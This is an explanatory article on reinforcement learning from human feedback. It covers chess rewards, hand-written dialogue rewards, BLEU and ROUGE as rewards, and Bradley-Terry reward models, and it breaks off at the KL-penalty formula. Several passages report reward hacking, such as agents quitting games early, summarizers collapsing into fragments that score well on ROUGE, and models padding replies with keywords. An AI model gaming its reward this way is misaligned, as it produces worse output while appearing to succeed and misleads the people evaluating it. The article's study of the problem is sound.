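# When reinforcement learning needs human feedback: conversational agents and alignment with human values

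## Reinforcement learning and the source of its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In its classical form, designers define the reward before training as a formula or program, such as the points in a video game or a win at chess. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a variant for tasks where nobody can write such a formula. People compare the system's outputs and judge which are better, and training then uses a reward learned from those judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's fame to ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced as a model trained with RLHF.

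### A game whose rules supply the reward

Chess illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. A chess program's policy takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. An *action* is one move, and an *episode* is one whole game. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to maximize, and in chess it comes from the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received a reward only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

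A policy can win one game and lose the next, so training aims to maximize the *expected reward*, the average over many episodes. A policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. Turning some losses into draws would raise this average.

In other tasks rewards arrive along the way. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns +1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is then a sum:

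J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over episodes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. With a single reward at the end of the game and γ = 1, the formula reduces to the average result.

AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, and trained by playing against itself without any person judging its moves. At each position, a search tried out possible continuations. Training then adjusted the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and adjusted a second output, a forecast of the game's result, towards the actual result. After four hours the program was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

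Reinforcement learning had succeeded in games long before that. Tesauro (1995) built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from the outcomes of games against itself and far surpassed earlier programs. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a result specialists had thought was at least ten years away.

### A language model as a policy

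A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This already makes it a policy. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat the user's prompt as the starting situation and each token as an action. The new situation is the old text with the new token added. *From r to Q* (2024) adds that a special end-of-text token ends the episode, as checkmate ends a game of chess.

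A language model has far more options than a chess program, though. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while the LLaMA models that Chaudhari and colleagues cite choose among 32,000 tokens at every step. A reply of 100 tokens is therefore one of roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Starting from random choices, as AlphaZero did, would be hopeless, so training has to start from a model that can already write.

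The reward usually arrives as one score for the whole reply. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to give feedback on half a sentence, and that the delay makes learning harder because a single score does not show which tokens contributed to it. Several common training methods give every token in the reply equal credit. Researchers can also treat the entire reply as one action and the episode as a single step, and they switch between this description and the token-by-token one as convenient.

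### One optimiser, different rewards

The optimiser is the procedure that changes the policy in response to the reward. An old and simple one, REINFORCE, fits on a line:

Δθ = α(r − b)e

The left side is the change to the model's parameters θ. On the right, α is the step size, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and e is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen actions more likely. If the baseline is an average reward of 0.6, a reply that scores 0.9 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.2 less likely.

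The formula works the same way wherever the value of r comes from. That value could come from the rules of chess, a calculator, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) accordingly describes a language model's environment as any external evaluator. Developers also use the same optimisers with different reward sources. OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization, a descendant of REINFORCE that discourages large policy updates, to train OpenAI Five to master the video game Dota 2. The same algorithm is the optimiser in the RLHF recipe that became standard for language models.

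Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in where the reward comes from. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a human defines and refines the objective during training in RLHF, whereas a designer specifies it ahead of time in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Lambert lists half a dozen differences between standard reinforcement learning and RLHF on language models, and concludes that the two look very different in practice. RLHF starts from a capable model where classical training starts from scratch, its episodes often last one step, it seldom discounts, and it usually penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point. These differences are real, but most come from working with language, and they mostly remain when a program that checks answers replaces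 the reward model. RLHF also doesn't require a language model, since it first became popular on Atari games and simulated robots.

### When a predefined reward works

Human judgements are expensive. Chaudhari and colleagues put the need at thousands to millions of data points, from many people whom somebody must first train to apply the same criteria. Where a predefined reward works, then, it is hard to see why anyone would pay for the alternative. It works when three conditions hold:

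1. A program can compute it.
2. It agrees with what people want, so that better outputs get higher scores.
3. It keeps agreeing with what people want once a system has trained hard to raise it.

A reward formula must keep matching what people want as training proceeds. It may rank ordinary outputs sensibly but fail on strange ones, and intensive training is very efficient at finding strange outputs with high scores. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples of this problem, usually called reward hacking, from simple game-like settings in which agents pile up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points.

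The rules of chess score only finished games, but that is enough to evaluate a single move, because a move is as good as the results it leads to on average. A program can determine the result of a game by applying the rules. Winning is also what people want from a chess engine, though perhaps not from a program meant to teach a nervous child. The reward continues to match what people want even when the engine plays better than any human, because the rules define checkmate the same way for every player.

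A designer could instead reward the program for capturing pieces, leaving the board and the optimiser unchanged. Captures are just as easy to count, and in ordinary games the side that captures more tends to win. But *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of study notes, warns that this reward can fail because the program may pursue captures even if it loses the game as a result.

The reward for a sum is almost as clear-cut as the reward for a chess game. Lambert's example asks for the total of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the reply, compare it with 77, and return 1 or 0. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable. This one matches what the person asking wants, which is the right total, except that a muddled derivation that happens to reach 77 also receives a 1. Lambert judges models in mathematics and coding to be robust enough against gaming the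 reward that most developers train in those areas without a reward model.

Suppose somebody writes to a chatbot, "My father died this morning and I don't know what to do," and the chatbot's reward is the number of sympathetic words in its reply. One reply might be, "I'm so sorry. Is anyone with you? Nothing has to be settled in the next hour." Another might open with "heartbreaking", "devastating" and "deepest condolences" and then give a five-point list about the stages of grief. The second would score higher, but most people would probably rather receive the first. Training the chatbot hard to maximise this count would make its replies worse still, until they contained only condolences.

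Other formulas do no better. Neither length nor similarity to a model letter can be the right measure, because the right answer depends on what this person needs. If the question was really about whom to telephone, a tender reply with no practical information is a bad one. These scores are easy to compute, but none of them agrees with what people want, even before a system is trained to maximize it. Chaudhari and colleagues make the same point using the example of humour, since a user may want a funny answer but nobody has criteria for funny that a program could apply.

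A person who reads two replies side by side can usually say which is better, often without being able to say why. Lambert thinks one of the main reasons RLHF works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a reward learned from people's choices is still an approximation of what they want, and when a system is trained hard to maximize it, the replies that score highest can differ from the ones people would prefer.

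### Imitation as the third option

Even if nobody can write the reward, developers don't necessarily need RLHF, because they could train the model to copy good replies without a reward.

Every language model starts by learning to copy text. In *pretraining*, the model reads a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to give a high probability to each token that comes next. This teaches it grammar, facts and many styles, but trains it to continue text rather than to help someone. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if filling in a quiz. *Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good replies, scoring only its predictions of the reply. After this training, the model answers the question about France with "Paris".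 The early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, used about 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

Training on demonstrations is a serious proposal for the bereaved user. An experienced counsellor can write a good reply without being able to say what makes it good, and a thousand such replies might teach a model a lot. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* distinguishes tasks that people can demonstrate but cannot specify from tasks that few people can perform but many can score, such as master-level chess. Conversation seems to belong to both groups, because people can demonstrate it and also judge it.

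Copying may fall short for several reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that learning from demonstrations requires good demonstrations, that it struggles to surpass the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like from a machine. They are writing about methods that infer a reward from demonstrations, but the same problems seem to apply to plain copying. Lambert adds that the training signals differ. Fine-tuning trains the model towards one particular reply, token by token, while RLHF scores whole replies that the model wrote itself and so can also mark some of them as worse.

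Opinion has been divided on how much that matters in practice. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase (instruction tuning is another name for supervised fine-tuning). He thinks the evidence has since gone against this view, but he has spent years building models with RLHF, so the evidence is worth examining separately.

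The claim that conversational agents require human feedback therefore implies that neither a hand-written reward nor a collection of good replies to copy is enough to train them. For which tasks do both fall short, so that training has to draw on people's judgements of the system's own output?

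## Attempts to write a reward for conversation and text

Researchers have written much more careful rewards for language than a count of sympathetic words, which nobody would seriously use. Some of these rewards worked, most clearly in conversations with a definite purpose, such as finding a restaurant.

### Restaurant search

Engineers at the University of Cambridge built a telephone system that helped callers choose among about 150 local restaurants. A caller could narrow the search by type of food, area and price, and then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, trained the system's policy on this reward:

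R = 20 × success − N

Here N is the number of turns in the call. Success is 1 if the system found a restaurant that matched the caller's request and gave them all the information they asked for about it, and 0 otherwise. A call that succeeds in 6 turns earns 14, one that succeeds in 12 turns earns 8, and one that fails after 6 turns earns −6. The policy only had to choose among 20 kinds of action, such as offering a restaurant or asking about the price range. Fixed templates supplied the words, so the reward didn't need to measure how well the system spoke.

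A program can compute this reward only if it has a record of what the caller wanted. In experiments, researchers provide one by paying people to call and giving each of them a task. Real callers have their own aims, which the program has no record of. Su and colleagues point out that in dialogue, unlike in games, even the meaning of success is ambiguous. Set tasks don't fully solve the problem, since paid callers strayed from their instructions at least 20% of the time. Suppose a caller's task is to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant. If she asks only for the number, gets it and hangs up satisfied, the program records a failure because the address never came up.

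The obvious alternative is to ask the caller whether the call succeeded. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) asked people after a call whether they had found all the information they were looking for. The answers were noisy because people forgot parts of their task or replied carelessly, so the researchers trained a model to predict from the record of a call whether the caller would rate it a success. The model also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, and the system asked for a rating only when the uncertainty was high. Otherwise, it used the prediction as the reward.

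This took about 150 ratings over 850 calls. Between the 500th and 850th call, callers rated 90.9% of the calls successful, compared with 87.1% for a policy that learned directly from every caller's rating. However, the model scored calls too favourably. Of the 2,096 calls it scored without using a rating, callers considered 204 failures, and the model identified only about half of those.

Even restaurant search ended up with a reward learned from human judgement, though it is unclear whether it needed one. Another policy in the same experiment took its reward from a network trained on 1,000 simulated calls, in which the program knew what each simulated caller wanted. After 400 to 500 calls, callers rated 89.0% of its calls successful, against 91.7% for the system that asked for ratings, a difference within the statistical error. But a simulator is expensive to build and only roughly imitates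 real callers. Su and colleagues also concede that task success may be too simple a goal for many commercial systems, since people care about other qualities of a conversation.

### Three formulas for a good conversation

Open conversation has no task to complete, but Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to write a reward for it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They started with a chatbot trained by imitation on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Such chatbots tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because the line is common in the training data and fits nearly every context. When two copies talked to each other, they soon started repeating themselves. In one sample conversation, they kept saying "See you later" to each other.

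The reward has three parts. *Ease of answering* is meant to discourage remarks that kill a conversation. The researchers wrote a list of eight dull replies and calculated, for each new utterance a:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the dull replies s. Nₛ is the number of tokens in s, and p(s | a) is the probability that the imitation-trained chatbot would reply to a with s. The score rises as the dull replies become less likely. For example, r₁ is about 0.7 if the chatbot gives each of their tokens a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if that probability is 0.05.

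*Information flow* discourages repetition:

r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂)

The network represents each utterance as a list of numbers, h₁ for the speaker's previous utterance and h₂ for the new one. The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Saying "See you later" twice gives a cosine of 1 and a score of 0, while a cosine of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3.

*Coherence* should stop the chatbot from earning the other two scores with nonsense:

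r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | q, p) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

Here p and q are the two preceding utterances, and Nₐ and N_q are the lengths of a and q. The first term is high when the new utterance, a, is a likely continuation. The second comes from a model that predicts q from a. "I don't know" scores badly on this term because it could follow almost anything, whereas "Ten seconds" suggests a question about time.

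The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃, with weights that the researchers set by hand.

The researchers trained the chatbot through self-play. They gave one copy of it a line from the subtitles, and it then talked with a second copy for up to five turns. The three formulas gave each utterance a reward, and the optimiser, a version of REINFORCE, made the utterances in high-scoring conversations more likely. AlphaZero also trained against itself, but the rules of chess determined who won, whereas the chatbot had only the formulas to score its conversations. Practice could therefore improve the chatbot only to the extent that the formulas correctly measured good conversation.

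Human judges compared the trained chatbot with a baseline that used only the coherence score. They saw 200 conversations, each between two copies of the same chatbot, and preferred the trained version by 72% to 12%, with the rest tied. They also found its single replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%. When asked which single reply was better, they favored the trained chatbot by 40% to 36%, which Li and colleagues do not count as a significant gain.

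These results fit what the formulas measure. The trained chatbot often ended its reply with a question. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" where the baseline said only "I'm 16." Such questions keep a conversation going, and judges clearly liked the effect over five turns, but they don't make each reply much better. The judges were also reading transcripts of a chatbot talking to itself, so the 72% is weak evidence of how much a person would have enjoyed talking to it.

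The conversations could still get stuck in loops. In one, a copy asks "How old are you?" and the other replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The first says "Daniel", the second asks "How old are you?", and the exchange repeats with the roles reversed. Information flow compares an utterance only with the same speaker's previous one, and in this loop neither speaker says the same thing twice in a row. The other formulas don't help much, because the questions are easy to answer and every reply suits the line before it, even though the conversation as a whole is absurd.

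A designer could compare each utterance with the whole conversation instead. But then the chatbot would lose reward for repeating a phone number to someone who had misheard it, and the designer would need to add an exception. Li and colleagues noticed a trade-off, since the chatbot sometimes avoided repetition by changing the subject. They conclude that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the rewards would come from people. A better set of formulas may exist, but the loop shows why the repairs may never end, since each new rule covers only the failures that somebody has already seen.

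### Scoring text against a reference

In another approach, somebody supplies a good answer, called a reference, and a program measures how closely the system's output resembles it. This way, nobody has to describe what makes text good. Researchers developed the two best-known measures for other purposes, BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries.

BLEU counts the short word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Let p₁ be the fraction of the output's single words that match, p₂ the fraction of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A sequence cannot match more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating a good word earns nothing. With equal weights, the score is:

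BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

The ROUGE measures give more weight to how much of the reference the output covers. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Researchers usually report an average of the share of the output that matches the reference and the share of the reference that the output covers.

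Suppose someone asks whether a shop is open at six on Sunday, and the reference answer is "No, the shop closes at five on Sundays." Two possible replies get these scores, ignoring punctuation:

| Reply | Right? | Words shared | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the shop closes at five on Sundays | No | 7 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sorry, it shuts at 5 pm that day | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0.13 |

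For the wrong reply, the four fractions are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 0.5, and the fourth root of 0.5 is 0.84. The right reply shares only the word "at", so it has no matching pair of words and its BLEU score is 0.

More references would help the right reply. If a second reference read "Sorry, it shuts at 5 on Sundays", five of the right reply's eight words would match. But the wrong reply would keep its 0.84, because BLEU counts a match with any reference and doesn't account for "Yes" reversing the meaning.

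Conversation is harder to score against a reference, because good replies can disagree with each other. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, which is sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0.

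To find out how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5, and kept the ratings of 23. Each rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to requests for technical help with Ubuntu, an operating system. The replies came from several dialogue models and from people. The researchers calculated how well each automatic score matched the ratings, using a correlation that is 1 if both put the replies in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

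On Twitter, the highest correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.36, for a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to two words. ROUGE's correlation was 0.12. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. The volunteers agreed well with one another, since the average ratings of two random halves of the group had a correlation of about 0.95. Word counts therefore mostly failed to measure a difference in quality that people could recognize.

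Some measures compare meanings rather than exact words. Liu and colleagues tested three that represent each word by numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, and their correlation with human judgement was only 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter. BERTScore, a later measure, also takes into account the context in which a word is used. According to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), it matches human judgement better than word overlap does on translation and long texts, but is less reliable on modern datasets and models.

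The study was small and used only one reference reply per conversation. The researchers expected BLEU to do better where the range of good answers is narrower. They also suggested training a model on people's ratings to score new replies as people would, which is close to the idea of a reward model.

### What training on ROUGE does to a summary

A score only weakly linked to quality might still be a useful reward if raising it improved the text. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tried this with about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles that had reference summaries. They first trained a model to imitate the summaries, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five human raters scored each summary from 1 to 10.

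| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised ROUGE scores, but the summaries got worse. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix began normally, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finally into single words such as "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's readable summary scored 41.58. ROUGE does not penalize unfinished sentences, and a stray common word may still match one in the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

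Combining the reward with imitation fixed the problem. The combined training still rewarded high ROUGE scores, but it also trained the model to predict the reference summaries word by word, which penalized fragments. It did better than imitation alone on every measure in the table. A flawed written reward can therefore help if another part of the training keeps the text normal. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar purpose in RLHF.

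Mixing in imitation may not reliably fix this problem. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, trained a different summarizer on a mix of ROUGE-L and imitation. ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often started reasonably and turned into nonsense as they got longer.

Scialom and colleagues then wrote a better reward. Their program makes questions by hiding names in the article, and a question-answering model tries to fill them in using only the summary. A good summary should contain the answers. On the human ratings from the earlier experiment, the model's confidence in the right answer correlated more strongly with readability (0.33) and relevance (0.31) than the ROUGE scores did (0.12 to 0.18). A reward that combined ROUGE-L with two question-answering scores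 raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability almost unchanged at 6.96.

The researchers had fitted the weights in that combination to people's ratings of the earlier summaries. When they weighted all three scores equally instead, relevance was slightly higher at 6.34, but readability fell to 5.94. Human ratings therefore helped shape this written reward, even though nobody rated summaries during training.

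### BLEU as a reward for a modern chatbot

These experiments used small networks that initially wrote poor text. Modern language models write much better text from the start, and *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU works surprisingly well as a reward for them. This is the strongest case for a written reward in open-ended language.

Chang and colleagues first tested how well BLEU predicts human preferences. They took about 900 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. They had several language models write reference answers, then predicted that users would prefer the reply with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, this was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two strong reward models (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model).

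Random guessing would pick the better reply 50% of the time, and always choosing the longer reply did so 65.1% of the time, so some of BLEU's success may come from its penalty on short replies. But BLEU also rewards content that users care about. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better reply scored higher because it shared the two language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. Good replies to a request like this vary less than good replies to an invitation to the cinema.

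For training, the researchers collected 50,000 prompts with reference answers, most of them writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's replies had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt. The optimiser, called GRPO, compared each reply's reward with the average of its group and made the better ones more likely. The researchers repeated the training with a reward model in place of BLEU, with random numbers as the reward, and with plain imitation of the references. Another language model graded the results on four sets of test questions. The average scores, out of 100, were:

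| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, equal number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward did nearly as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, somewhat worse on the smaller one, and slightly better on Llama. On creative writing, where a single reference answer seems least suitable, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. Its answers were more factual with BLEU than with the reward model on two of three sets of questions, and about equally factual on the third.

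Two people compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which training had produced them. One judged the BLEU-trained reply as good or better in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both judges had co-authored the paper, but neither had seen the replies before. The evidence is modest, but it shows no sign of the collapse that ROUGE caused in the summarizers.

The last two rows of the table suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the benefit may have come from the references themselves. Models trained to imitate the references for as many steps as reinforcement learning took matched the models trained with the BLEU reward on Llama and beat them on both Qwen models. Chang and colleagues rightly note that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair, but a reward for resembling the reference is also a loose form of imitation.

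BLEU did worse in later comparisons. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 prompts with new references and a newer reward model. The smaller model scored 23.8 when trained with BLEU, 28.8 with the reward model and 26.7 with imitation. The larger one scored 31.6, 37.3 and 36.3. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained with a reward model beat the BLEUBERI version by roughly 13 points on open-ended tests. That comparison is between two finished models, so other differences in their training may explain part of the gap.

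The same experiment by Jiang and colleagues also included a better reference-based reward. A language model picks out the key points of each reference and a few keywords for each point. During training, a program checks whether the keywords appear in the reply in the right order, and runs small tests of style, such as length and formatting. With this reward, the smaller model scored 31.1 and the larger 39.8, both higher than with the reward model. Checking the order was essential, because when the researchers only counted the keywords, the smaller model learned to write very long replies that included as many as possible, and its score dropped to 17.8.

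A program can compute a reward that competes with a learned one on open-ended tasks, without using raters or a reward model during training. This result is evidence against the claim that only a reward learned from human comparisons can train a conversational model.

### Who wrote the reference answers

The BLEU formula contains no information about what people like. All of that has to come from the references, so their origin matters.

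In the main BLEUBERI experiments, 45.2% of the references in the pool of 50,000 were written by people. They came from three existing collections, which supplied 22,588 prompts. Language models such as ChatGPT had written the other 27,412. Since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, a new model that learns to resemble its answers picks up some of the raters' preferences too, including tone, layout, length and when to refuse. (These shares describe the whole pool, and the 5,000 hardest prompts may have had a different mix.)

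Chang and colleagues also tried BLEU with references from one language model at a time, using 1,000 prompts and the larger Qwen model. Mixed human and machine references gave the best result, 45.3. References from OpenAI's o4-mini gave 42.9 and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42.4, close to the reward model's 44.1. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3, although Gemini ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena. Gemini's answers were very long. In the earlier test on Arena prompts, they were 4.5 times the length of the replies scored against them.

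Human preferences also shaped the design. The researchers decided BLEU was worth trying based on Arena users' choices, and they filled the training pool with writing tasks because BLEU scores had matched human preferences well on those. The match was poor on mathematics, where the same answer can take many forms.

It is hard to measure how much the references reflect human preferences. People wrote nearly half of them as demonstrations, and most of the rest probably owe part of their quality to raters who had worked on an earlier model. The experiments don't separate these influences. A cleaner test would use references only from people, or only from a model never trained on human preferences, and measure how much of the gain remained. The same doubt applies to the keyword reward of Jiang and colleagues, since GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI chat model, wrote its references and chose its keywords.

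BLEUBERI shows that developers don't need new human comparisons when they already have good reference answers for the training prompts. But a copy of the reference gets the highest possible BLEU score, so even a better reply loses points wherever its wording differs.

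## How human comparisons become a reward

People can compare two replies without a reference answer. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output, and a system in training may produce millions, far more than people can read. In RLHF, people compare a small sample of the outputs, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to predict how people would judge the rest.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made learning a reward from human comparisons practical for large neural networks. They were interested in tasks like scrambling an egg, where it is hard to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task may not work either, since a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. But people can still recognise when the robot does the task well.

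### A backflip from 900 comparisons

One of the tasks was to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and either picked the better clip or marked the pair as equally good or impossible to compare. After 900 of these judgements, which took less than an hour, the robot could consistently flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers both gave the feedback and judged the result, but a backflip is easy to check on video.

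Three processes ran at the same time. As the robot practised, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward. A program picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to the person. The reward model trained on all the judgements collected so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

Backflips have no official score, so the researchers also used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system. The comparisons came either from people, mostly hired contractors, or from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the system to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Human judgements were usually only slightly less useful than the program's.

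Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. Players score in Enduro by overtaking other cars, which a beginner almost never does by chance. People tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking. Human judgement can therefore help even when a predefined reward exists.

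The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behaviour and learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed prevented this.

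### From choices to scores

The same steps work for a language model, with replies in place of video clips. The model writes two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the best. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the score r.

To learn scores from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is:

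P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Developers therefore choose the zero point for convenience, for example by setting the average score of the starting model's outputs to 0.

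Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores reply A one point higher than reply B. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers that of the other, but the adjustment is almost three times as large when the rater's choice contradicts the scores.

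Disagreement between raters also helps determine the gap between two replies' rewards. If 100 people compare the same two replies and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by almost exactly 1. A gap of 3 would fit the majority better, but the loss on the 27 judgements for B would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.86. Developers often pay for only one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from what raters chose in similar cases.

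The formula assumes that people almost never pick the worse option when the gap in reward is large. But raters sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the choices were random.

### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

People find it hard to score replies out of ten consistently, even though a score seems to contain more information than a choice between two replies. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, and a rater who has just read several terrible replies may become more generous. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as exact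 numbers.

Comparisons can work better than perfectly accurate scores. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their reward model to predict the true reward of each clip and another to predict only which of two clips had the higher reward. On the robot tasks, the version trained on comparisons did much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict exactly. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better.

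According to Lambert, training on comparisons is still common practice. Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer a reply, such as on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced these ratings to a simple choice before training the reward model. Lambert also warns that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative. If both replies to a medical question are wrong, a rater may still pick the clearer one, and the comparison does not record that it is wrong.

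### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Once developers have a reward model, they could simply train the policy to get the highest possible score. But the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that raters saw, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, called the KL penalty. The full reward for a reply y to a prompt x is:

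R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

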